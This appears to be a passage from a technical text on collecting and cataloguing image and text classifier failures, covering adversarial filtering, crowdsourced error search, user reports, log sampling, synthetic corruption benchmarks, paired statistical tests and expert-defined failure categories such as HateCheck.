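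The last step is slow but necessary, because the filter keeps photographs with wrong labels as well as those the classifier gets wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 downloaded photographs have the wrong label, and that the classifier misclassifies 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 photographs. It will also disagree with nearly all of the 100 wrong labels, often because it is right. About 595 photographs pass the filter, and 17% of them (100/595) have a wrong label, up from 1% before filtering.

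The students memorised the class names and worked on the two sets for several months. In the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), team member Basart mentions reviewing over 1,000 images for a single class. The finished ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, or about 38 per class.

ImageNet-O applies the same idea to new classes. The team removed the 1,000 known classes from the larger ImageNet collection, kept the images that a ResNet-50 still assigned to a known class with high confidence, and chose 2,000 of these by hand. Selecting for confidence may help to explain the contamination of ImageNet-O, because a classifier is also confident when it correctly recognises a known object.

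### What the filtered images showed

The table gives some of the results that Hendrycks and colleagues published. They are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks date from 2012 to 2020 and later ones score much higher.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 15.4% |
| VGG16 | 2.6% | 16.6% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% | 16.2% |
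| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a detector picks out the OOD images. Precision is the share of rejected images that are OOD, and the AUPR averages it over all thresholds. Guessing gives an AUPR of 16.7%, because ImageNet-O makes up a sixth of the test images. With the MSP as the score, half of these networks did no better than guessing.

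On ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, such networks usually get at least 90% right. None of the networks in the table was used to filter the photographs, so the photographs that fooled two ResNet-50s also fooled networks of quite different designs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

Training on images with altered textures, a popular remedy, had helped networks handle artificial corruptions much better, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Training on 80% of ImageNet-A brought no clear improvement on the remaining 20%, which suggests that the errors have many causes.

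After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the team described several recurring errors. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, apparently because they had learned the usual surroundings as part of the class. The team also saw less consistent errors, such as predictions of a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in successive frames of one swimming alligator.

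The filter selects difficult images but doesn't show why they are difficult, and the obvious explanation can be wrong. Borji cropped the 393 ImageNet-A images in the eleven classes shared with D2O to the object of interest. The networks did better on the crops in every class, despite their low resolution, so part of the difficulty came from cluttered scenes rather than the objects themselves. Cataloguing all 393 images under "unusual object" would have misdescribed many of them.

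Adversarial filtering misses images that the filtering network classifies correctly, even if other networks fail on them. In ImageNet-A, the 15% rule also removes near misses, in which the correct class came a close second. The choice of classes excludes fine distinctions, such as those between similar breeds of dog. The cap of 15 hides which confusions are common, although a developer would probably want to fix those first.

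### Paying people to find errors

Filtering needs a large pool of inputs with at least rough labels, and many tasks don't have one. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) worked with a classifier that flags web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. If the classifier labels a hateful page as harmless, the firm using it usually doesn't find out.

Checking random pages is an impractical way to find hateful pages that a classifier misses. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hateful, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one missed hateful page (0.001 × 0.05 = 1/20,000), and about 1,000 of those pages would be harmless ones wrongly flagged as hateful.

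Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look for pages that the classifier gets wrong. Other people judged the submitted pages. The team needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first the workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether a page had counted, so they couldn't tell if they were searching well. When the team added instant feedback from the classifier, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which are much easier to find than hateful pages that it has missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The team then set separate tasks for the two kinds of error, so that the system could automatically reject pages of the wrong kind.

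The last change tied payment to the classifier's confidence. A worker earned the maximum of 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong with full confidence, and less if it had been unsure. Workers also earned a small bonus for a page that the classifier got right but was unsure about. The team wanted to find what they call "unknown unknowns", errors that the classifier makes with confidence. A system that refers doubtful cases to a person never refers these, so nobody would think to check them.

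For comparison, the team had people check a random sample of pages spread evenly across the range of confidence scores. This is a common way to find more errors because it includes many pages the classifier is unsure about. The table gives the share of checked pages that the classifier got wrong.

| Classifier | Spread-out random sample | Paid search |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |

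These figures may overstate how well the paid search worked. Workers could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so they had probably tried and dropped others, which the percentages leave out. The difference in how severe the errors were matters more. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless. Most of the errors in the random sample were near the decision boundary, where a small change in the score would have changed the answer.

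Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the workers had found patterns or isolated oddities. They trained a new classifier on some of the errors the workers found and tested it on the rest. It did fairly well, so these errors have features in common. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a classifier trained on those did poorly on the ones the workers found, so the two methods had evidently found different kinds of error. But some of the regularity may come from the workers, who could have been using the same search terms or visiting the same sites.

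Paying workers to search for errors costs little for what they find. The team paid at most 50 cents for each error, plus one cent for every five pages submitted, though they also had to pay the people who checked the pages. The workers miss whatever they don't think to look for, which may include rare kinds of hate speech such as hatred of dwarves, a real example that Attenberg and colleagues mention.

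*Beat the Machine* had several successors. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) describes a method that learns simple rules approximating how the classifier reaches its confident answers. It then gives a worker one rule as a starting point and challenges them to find a case where it fails. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* later introduced CATS4ML, an open contest for photographs run by Google.

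### Reports from users

People who use a classifier encounter its mistakes without being paid to find them. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) propose collecting users' short descriptions of how or why the classifier failed. They imagine a passport kiosk that checks whether travellers are wearing glasses and has a box where they can complain if it gets this wrong.

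Their experiment was more modest. They trained a glasses detector on photographs of celebrities to over 99% accuracy and collected images on which it failed. Workers on Mechanical Turk each looked at three of these images and wrote a one-sentence report on why the detector might have got each one wrong. The task took about five minutes and paid a dollar, so the 163 reports cost about $54. The team also collected 55 reports on a photo-captioning program.

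Reading hundreds of sentences is slow, so the team built a tool called Deblinder, which extracts key phrases and places those with similar meanings close together on a map. A developer groups reports into a hypothesis, such as "thin frames", and tests it by finding new images that fit or by editing an image to see if the answer changes. Ten people with experience in machine learning tried the tool on the glasses reports. Seven named thin, clear or missing rims as a cause of failure, five named dark or tinted lenses, and four named covered eyes. The caption reports showed that the program often mentioned a nonexistent frisbee when describing images of standing dogs.

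To test whether these hypotheses were useful, the team retrained the detector with 673 extra images of clear glasses and covered faces. A second version got 644 extra images of people with and without glasses, which were not chosen to target the suspected failures. The first version did better at almost every training set size, although the benefit shrank as the set grew. This is decent evidence that the reports had identified real gaps in the training data.

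However, the study didn't test whether users discover failures, because the workers saw only images that the team already knew from their labels to be failures. In use, somebody has to notice the mistake and care enough to report it. Cabrera and colleagues found that the method suits tasks where people can understand both the input and the output, such as captioning, but not tasks such as analysing financial data. Even on a suitable task, people won't report a failure that has no visible effect. Nobody would have reported the delivery van's black frame, since nobody noticed that the headlights were on. People who benefit from a mistake, such as the author of a hateful page that the filter let through, are also unlikely to report it.

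Reports also omit how many people used the system, so counting them doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose 40 reports mention thin frames and 20 mention thick ones. If 5,000 people with thin frames and 1,000 with thick frames used the kiosk, the reported failure rates are 0.8% and 2%, so thick frames appear to be the worse problem despite fewer reports. Users' explanations for the failures are also guesses. Cabrera and colleagues point out that people with clear frames might happen to wear them low on the nose, and that the position could be the real cause.

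### Sampling the deployment log

A developer who wants to know how often a failure occurs has to draw inputs at random from those the classifier receives in use. The procedure is to log every input, or a random share of them, then draw a sample and have people label it. If n is the sample size and p is the share of errors, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the van's developers label 2,000 random frames and find 16 errors. The estimated error rate is 0.8%, with a margin of about 0.4 percentage points. They can make the same calculation for errors in snow or in tunnels, but the estimate will be rough if there are only a handful.

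A sample that deliberately includes more doubtful frames can also support an estimate, as long as the developers know how likely each frame was to be chosen. Say the classifier's confidence is above 0.9 on 98% of frames. The developers label 500 random frames from this group and find 2 errors (0.4%), then label 500 from the remaining 2% and find 100 errors (20%). The raw error rate is 102 in 1,000, or 10.2%, which is far too high. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives

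0.98 × 0.4% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 0.8%

The confident errors contribute 0.39 percentage points of this and the doubtful ones 0.40. About half of all the errors in use are therefore confident ones, yet they account for only 2 of the 102 that the developers found. The paid search for hate speech did well against just this kind of sample. (Two errors are a thin basis for an estimate, and the true rate among confident frames could easily be three times as high.)

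Random sampling takes a lot of work per error found, and a log covers only conditions that have already occurred, so a sample from August contains no snow. The log also has to be complete. If the van saves only low-confidence frames, random sampling from the log cannot recover the others.

### How filtering distorts comparisons

Researchers can't fairly compare a classifier with others on a set of inputs built from that classifier's mistakes. This is selection bias, where the way inputs are chosen affects the results measured on them.

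Suppose a curator has 10,000 photographs and three classifiers. Classifier A gets 1,000 wrong, B gets 1,200 wrong, and C gets 1,400 wrong, so A is the best and C the worst. A and B are both wrong on 600 of the photographs. The table shows the error rates on the sets that the curator could build. (The overlaps between C's errors and the others' are invented too.)

| Photographs kept | Number | A | B | C |
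|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Those A gets wrong | 1,000 | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| Those B gets wrong | 1,200 | 50% | 100% | 58% |
| Those both A and B get wrong | 600 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Those A or B or both get wrong | 1,600 | 62.5% | 75% | 56% |

On the set filtered with A, the best classifier, A has an error rate of 100% and the worst classifier has the lowest error rate. A's 100% contains no information about A, because the curator removed every photograph A classified correctly. B's 60% is the share of A's mistakes that B also makes, not B's error rate on any natural set of photographs.

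Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect in language models. They filtered test sets with 18 different models and found that the models they tested did worse on sets filtered by stronger models. They also examined ANLI and AdversarialQA, two sets whose makers had collected questions with a model in the loop to make them difficult. Using a stronger model in the loop lowered scores broadly, but lowered that model's own scores disproportionately.

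On ImageNet-A, the two filtering networks would score zero by construction, so Hendrycks and colleagues report a newly trained ResNet-50. This is fairer, but the new network has the same design and training data as the filters and probably shares more of their mistakes than other networks do. It scores below VGG16, an older design, by about 35 images out of 7,500, which is too small a gap to prove that the filter was responsible. The large gaps in the table, such as 2% against 28%, are also hard to interpret. DeiT-base may be much better on difficult photographs in general, or it may make different mistakes from a ResNet-50, and ImageNet-A alone can't show which.

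The same bias affects errors that workers find by attacking one classifier and failures that users report after using one product. Keyword search avoids this bias if the curator chooses inputs without looking at any classifier's output.

### Making a filtered set fairer

One remedy is to filter with several models of different designs, but the result depends on how the curator combines them. Keeping only the photographs that all the models get wrong, as with the two ResNet-50s, gives every filtering model an error rate of 100%. Keeping those that at least one model gets wrong works better. In the example, this set contains all of A's and B's errors, so it ranks those two correctly, with error rates of 62.5% and 75%. It still favours C, because the curator discarded the photographs that both A and B got right, and 500 of C's errors were among them. More filtering models would reduce this advantage,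 but a newly released classifier, like C, will not have been one of the filtering models.

Another remedy is to keep an unfiltered comparison sample. Before filtering, the curator sets aside a random part of the pool, say 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs, and reports every classifier's results on both this sample and the filtered set. The sample shows which classifier is better on the whole pool, while the filtered set supplies enough failures to study. A sample of 2,000 has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points here, so it could distinguish A from C but might not distinguish A from B. Its results also apply only to the pool. Tagged Flickr photographs differ from what a van's camera records, so measuring how well a classifier does on the van's images requires a sample from the log.

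The curator should also keep a record of the rejected candidates, ideally the files themselves, noting the stage at which each one was dropped and why. If the 9,000 photographs that A got right are still available, anyone can run B on them and find its 600 errors. Adding B's 600 errors on the filtered set gives 1,200 out of 10,000, a true error rate of 12%. Storing the rejected files takes little effort compared with months of reviewing. The counts that Hendrycks and colleagues give for dragonflies are a useful start, but testing a new classifier on the rejected candidates requires the files.

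The source field of each catalogue entry should name the method that found the input. For a filtered entry, it should also give the exact version of the filtering model and the rule used, such as the 15% limit. A user comparing two classifiers can then leave out the entries selected using either one and check whether the ranking changes.

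## Generating corrupted and artificial inputs

If the delivery van's camera sends a black frame once in a million frames, a log of ten million frames will hold about ten of them, perhaps all from the same morning. Software can make one instantly by setting every pixel to zero. Generating inputs is also better when a test has to control the strength of a fault or compare the same scene with and without it. A log may contain many snowy streets, but it won't contain the same street at the same moment without snow, so if the classifier fails on a snowy street, the snow may not be the reason.

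### Fixed corruptions at graded strength

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known collection of artificially damaged photographs. It was made with software that damages each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in 15 ways, grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 damaged versions. Where possible, the software also varies the damage at random. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud.

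Fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of a reference network, AlexNet. If E(s) is the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

CE = Σ E(s) / Σ E_ref(s)

where both sums run over the five severities. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts the error rate on clean images:

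relative CE = Σ (E(s) − E_clean) / Σ (E_ref(s) − E_ref,clean)

The two can disagree, as these invented results for fog show.

| Network | Error on clean images | Errors in fog, summed over severities | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 350% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 20% | 200% | 57% | 80% |
| B | 35% | 215% | 61% | 32% |

Network A makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog raises its error rate much more than B's. Similarly, in the original results, the average corruption error fell from 100% for AlexNet to 77% for ResNet-50, while the average relative corruption error hardly improved and may have got slightly worse. Most of the apparent gain in robustness came from fewer errors on clean images.

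These results are old, but the corruptions still greatly reduce the accuracy of some newer networks. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that a ResNet-50 falls from 80% accuracy on clean images to 44% in simulated snow, and a DeiT from 85% to 69%. A ConvNeXt is the most accurate of the three on clean images, at 86%, but falls to 65% in snow, below the DeiT.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the damaged images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. A curator who uses their software can remove this extra difference between the clean and damaged copies by saving both the same way. Hendrycks and Dietterich also ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, since the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier performs on damage it hasn't seen.

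The expected response also needs checking at each severity. ImageNet-C keeps the original label throughout, but if fog is thick enough to hide the street and the entry's expected response is still "town street", a correct refusal will be counted as a failure.

### Plain colours, stripes and noise

Alongside NINCO's natural images, Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 "OOD unit-tests", each a set of 400 images made by a simple recipe. Some sets don't start from photographs. One is entirely black, another is entirely white, and others contain random shades of grey, coloured stripes or random pixels. Another set consists of ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled. A classifier is expected to decline to classify any of these images.

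They suggest counting a unit test as failed if the detector's FPR exceeds 10%, and reporting the number of failed tests separately from the results on photographs. An FPR of 20% on single-colour images would be alarming, but it would barely change an average over dozens of classes.

The table gives the FPR on five of the tests for two networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection. "Cosine" is a score based on the angle between an image's internal features and the average features of each class.

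| Network and score | Black | White | Grey | Single random colour | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% | 0% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

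With either ViM or Mahalanobis distance, the ConvNeXt accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution. On NINCO's photographs, it had a lower average FPR with ViM (41.5%) than with the MSP, so a developer who tested only on photographs would choose ViM.

Even similar tests are not redundant. The ConvNeXt with ViM rejects nearly all images of a single random colour but fails on black images. Across the 26 networks in the study, ViM and Mahalanobis distance each failed several unit tests on at least 21, while the cosine score did so on 7.

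The 400 images in a set are not always 400 separate trials. The black images differ only in size and file format, so they are close to one image repeated, which is why the result tends to be 0% or 100%. A single black image would have exposed a fault almost as well. The grey set covers many shades, so the ViT's 46% with ViM is more informative, because it shows that ViM detects some shades and misses others.

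### Varying snow and style with a generative model

Noise and plain colours are easy to program. Convincing snow on a street is harder, but a diffusion model can draw it by turning random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. Prompting for "a picture of a dog" and then "a picture of a dog in snow" gives only two settings, snow or no snow, and the second picture may show a different dog in a different pose.

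Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, found a way to add the snow gradually. They start with Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model, and train a small set of weight changes, called a LoRA adapter, that pushes its pictures from "dog" towards "dog in heavy snow". They then add the adapter to the model's weights in an adjustable amount:

new weights = original weights + s × adapter

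At s = 0 the picture is unchanged, and a larger s normally gives more snow. To keep the dog in the same pose, they leave the adapter off for the first quarter of the steps, when the model sets the layout, and start from the same random noise for every value of s.

Each adapter works for one class and one change, so 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes required 1,400 adapters and about 2,000 GPU hours of training. Six of the changes are weather or airborne dust, and eight are styles such as cartoon, tattoo and plush toy. The published set has 192,168 images at six values of s, from 0 to 2.5.

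A graded series like this lets a tester look for a failure point, the smallest s at which the classifier gives the wrong class. Suppose a classifier labels a generated dog correctly at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 but calls it a wolf at 2. Its failure point on that series is 2, although the label could have changed anywhere between 1.5 and 2. The distribution of failure points over many series shows whether the classifier's accuracy declines gradually or drops suddenly.

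Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. Failures built up gradually in snow, but many classifiers failed abruptly at about 1.5 in cartoon style, possibly because ImageNet has a class called "comic book". Whether "comic book" then counts as a mistake depends on the catalogue's rule. The table gives some accuracies averaged over all 14 changes. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

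| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |

The ConvNeXt starts 6 percentage points above CLIP and finishes 3 points below it. With about 32,000 images at each value of s, this reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. A test at a single strength would have ranked either model higher, depending on the strength chosen.

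Among networks of similar size and training data, a newer design called VMamba had the lowest relative corruption error averaged over the changes (0.57), followed by DeiT3 (0.61), ConvNeXt (0.69), ResNet-152 (0.79) and a standard ViT (0.93). The order changed when Dünkel and colleagues corrected for accuracy on unaltered images, and ConvNeXt moved ahead of DeiT3. Larger networks also did better, but their higher accuracy on unaltered images explained the advantage.

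They conclude that learning from unlabelled images first helps more than supervised training on a larger labelled collection. Their figures support this for two of the three methods compared, which score 0.64 and 0.67 against 0.72, but not for the third, which scores 0.73.

### A paired test

Comparing the same scene with and without a fault is more sensitive than comparing two separate sets of pictures. Suppose the van's developers take 100 frames and use software like Ceccarelli and Secci's to darken each one, as a half-stuck shutter would. The street is still visible, so the expected response doesn't change. The classifier gives these (invented) results.

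| | Right after darkening | Wrong after darkening |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 77 | 11 |
| Wrong before | 2 | 10 |

Accuracy falls from 88% to 79% when the same 100 frames are darkened. Only the 13 frames whose results changed provide evidence about the effect of darkening, since the other 87 gave the same result both times. If the figures had come from two separate samples of 100 frames, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points, and a fall of 9 points could easily be chance.

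If darkening made no difference overall, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 in 13 tosses is

2 × (78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 ≈ 2.2%

where 78, 13 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 11, 12 and 13 heads, and 8,192 is the number of possible sequences. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. The margin of error on the difference also shrinks. With b frames going from right to wrong, c from wrong to right, and n frames in all, it is approximately

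1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which gives 7 points here, so the fall is 9 points, plus or minus 7.

The catalogue should include both counts, because the fall in accuracy alone doesn't show how many answers changed. If 20 frames had gone from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, accuracy would still have fallen by 9 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The developers would know that darkening often changes the classifier's answer, but they wouldn't have good evidence that it makes the answers worse. Frames that go from wrong to right are also worth examining, because darkness may have hidden a distracting object or the classifier may have scored two classes almost equally.

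ImageNet-P, an earlier benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published with ImageNet-C, also counts changes in this way. It consists of short sequences in which, for example, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. They measure how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next. This "flip probability" needs no correct labels, which saves labelling work, but it does not distinguish a corrected mistake from a new one.

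### Lost objects and unintended changes

A generative model can turn a dog into something else, whereas darkening a photograph can't. As s grows, the dog may become unrecognisable, and a classifier that then no longer outputs "dog" is correct. A catalogue of generated images therefore needs a check that the labelled object is still recognisable, just as NINCO needed a check for known objects in images meant to contain only unknown ones.

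Dünkel and colleagues built an automatic filter from four comparisons. Two measure how well the image matches a text description of the class, and two measure how similar it is to the unaltered image. The filter discards an image if at least two of the four give a poor result. To test it, 14 graduate students labelled the difficult images in a trial set, with two students per image. The filter removed 88% of the images that had lost their object and 12% of those that hadn't. A simpler filter that compares images only with text removed 90% and 36% respectively. The good images it discards tend to be hard ones, and losing them makes classifiers look more robust than they are.

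As a final check, people looked at 300 random images from the finished set and judged that 3 (1%) no longer showed the object. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 0.2% and 3%. The share is probably higher at the strongest settings, where the trial set lost the most images. The trial set covered only snow and cartoon style, so the filter's figures may not hold for the other 12 changes.

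The filter uses no networks trained on ImageNet, so as not to favour or penalise the classifiers that most people would test. It still introduces a selection bias, because it relies on CLIP and DINOv2, and versions of both are among the classifiers tested. Images whose object these networks can no longer recognise are more likely to be missing from the set. This is the reverse of the bias in adversarial filtering, and it may explain part of the slow decline of CLIP and DINOv2 in the table above.

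The generated images may also fail to show the intended change. At s = 1, people could clearly identify it in only 24% of the images. This rose to 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. High accuracy at s = 1 is therefore partly due to images where the change, such as snow, isn't visible. The scale also has no physical unit, so a classifier that fails at 2 in fog and 1.5 in snow does not necessarily tolerate more fog than snow.

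A generator may also add unrequested details. If most of the snowy dogs in its training data are huskies pulling sledges, increasing the snow could also add a thicker coat or a harness, and a classifier might fail because of those. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that such associations remain and that the intended change does not always cause the failure. A curator can catch the obvious cases by comparing each failed image with its unaltered version.

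Generated pictures may be too clean as well. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs kept 70% of its accuracy under simulated sensor noise (falling from 80.1% to 56.3%), while one trained on generated images kept 12% (falling from 42.9% to 5.1%). The paper's explanation is that real photographs contain some noise and blur, which generated ones lack. If so, a generated image of a snowy street lacks flaws that the van's camera would add, and may be easier to classify than a real photograph.

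### Do the failures carry over to real inputs?

Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated pictures with OOD-CV, a collection of photographs that includes objects in real snow, rain and fog. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training images, then tested it on both sets. Its accuracy on generated weather stayed near 95% up to s = 1.5 and then fell, with the largest drop in fog. Its accuracy on the photographs was much lower, at 70% in snow, 66% in rain and 63% in fog.

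They attribute the gap to other difficulties in the photographs, such as poor image quality or half-hidden objects. This is plausible, and their example photographs show such problems. But the same gap would appear if the generated weather were too mild, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations. Accuracy is lowest on fog in both sets, which is mildly encouraging, but OOD-CV has only 24 fog photographs, so the 63% accuracy on them has a margin of error of about 19 points.

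Training gives more indirect support. Dünkel and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on a mix of real and generated images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of real drawings, toys and other renditions of familiar classes, rose from 27% to 38%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80% to 78%. The generated styles must therefore share something useful with the real ones, but this doesn't show that a classifier that fails on a generated tattoo will also fail on a real one.

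The most direct evidence comes from segmentation, a neighbouring task in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation networks trained on street scenes in ordinary conditions. They scored each network on similar scenes with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity, and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores across networks. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

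| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute overall and that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions, but their own results for fog and night are evidence against this. Scores on simulated fog account for only 12% of the variation in scores on real fog (the squared correlation), so simulated fog would be little help in choosing a network for a foggy route.

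Simulated frost predicts performance in real fog better than simulated fog does, which raises doubts about the high correlations as well. A corruption can be a good predictor without resembling the real condition, possibly because some networks are better at everything. That would produce a correlation between almost any two tests. Correlation also depends on the order and spacing of the networks' scores, not on the size of the loss. If every network lost 5 points in simulated snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect.

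None of these studies found a failure on generated inputs and then looked for the same failure on matching real ones. A curator can do this on a small scale before anyone acts on the result. The van's developers could fit a camera whose shutter can be held half closed, photograph 50 streets with the shutter open and again with it half closed, and repeat the paired test. If the real dim frames cause far fewer errors than the simulated ones, the simulation is inaccurate and the developers should correct it before adding more entries. For a generated input, the source field should list the software or generative model and its version, the strength setting, the random seed and the original image, so that others can recreate the entry or leave all generated inputs out of a comparison.

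## Defining categories of failure with experts

A developer can't fix several hundred failures one at a time, so somebody has to sort them into groups. Curators usually ask experts in the subject to do this, such as radiologists or people who monitor online abuse. They can write the categories before anyone runs the classifier, or draw them from its mistakes. Either way, they first have to decide what the categories describe.

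### Input, mistake and presumed cause

A category can describe the input (a dark or half-hidden scene), the mistake (confusing two similar classes) or the presumed cause (relying on the background). Suppose the delivery van passes under a railway bridge at dusk while a lorry blocks half the view. The expected response is "town street", but the classifier outputs "tunnel". A catalogue with a single list of categories might include "dark", "partly hidden", "street-tunnel confusion" and "relies on brightness". All four fit the frame, so four careful annotators could each choose a different one.

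Counts of failures mean little when a single set of labels mixes properties of the input, explanations of the failure and the classes confused. If annotators file 30 of 100 failures under "dark", 20 under "relies on brightness" and 50 under "street-tunnel confusion", the number of dark frames could be anywhere from 30 to 100. Recording each of the three kinds of information in its own field avoids the problem.

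| Field | The frame under the bridge | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Dark; partly hidden | Never, unless somebody corrects it |
| Mistake | Town street labelled as tunnel | With each classifier version |
| Presumed cause | Relies on brightness | With each version, and with new evidence |

The three fields also need different evidence. Anyone can fill in the first by looking at the frame, and the second by comparing the output with the expected response. The third is a hypothesis until somebody tests it, for instance by brightening the frame and running the classifier again. If the output changes to "town street", brightness probably played a part, though a paired test on many dark frames would be stronger evidence than a single frame.

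Lists written by experts often mix the three kinds. In the list of unintended failures by Siva Kumar and colleagues, "common corruption" describes the input, while "incomplete testing" describes an oversight by the developers. "Distributional shifts" covers systems that can't adapt to an environment different from the one they were tested in. A noisy frame from a new, untested camera fits all three categories. This overlap does little harm in a list meant as a shared vocabulary, but it would make a count of failures unreliable.

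*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and recorded attributes of the images separately from their class labels. One attribute marks objects that people can identify only by reading text in the picture. Qwen3-VL, a model trained on both pictures and language, was 16 percentage points more accurate on images with this attribute than on single-label images in general, while EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, was 7 points less accurate. The same attribute therefore corresponds to a weakness in only one of the two models.

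### Categories set in advance: HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) defined categories in advance for classifiers that label short English texts as hateful or not. They count abuse as hateful if it targets a protected group, such as Muslims or disabled people, or somebody for belonging to one. Each category, which they call a functionality, is a kind of text that a classifier should label correctly, such as direct threats or reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use about themselves.

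The team took some categories from earlier research, which had described types of hate and weaknesses of classifiers. For others, they interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. The interviewers began with open questions about online hate, then asked what moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal system would do. Most interviewees had no technical training but had dealt with moderation systems for years. Their most common concern was that these systems flag counter-speech, where people quote a hateful post to condemn it.

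This work produced 59 candidate categories. The team dropped those that require context beyond a single text and those where people disagree about the right label. They excluded humour for the second reason, because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values. Of the 29 remaining categories, 18 cover ways of expressing hate and 11 cover harmless texts that differ from hateful ones as little as possible. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants", so a classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will get one of them wrong.

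The researchers wrote most of the texts as templates with a gap for a group's name, and filled the gap with each of seven groups. They trained ten annotators and had five of them label each of the 3,901 texts. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For 22 texts, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these texts and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728.

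The annotators checked whether each text was hateful, but they didn't check its category, which the text's writer had chosen. The kappa of 0.93 therefore doesn't measure whether two experts would sort posts written by someone else into the same 29 categories.

The team tested two copies of the language model BERT, each trained further on a different collection of labelled tweets. They also tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, in December 2020 and January 2021. The table gives the percentage of texts that each labelled correctly.

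| Kind of text | Correct label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly expressed hatred | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implied insult | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
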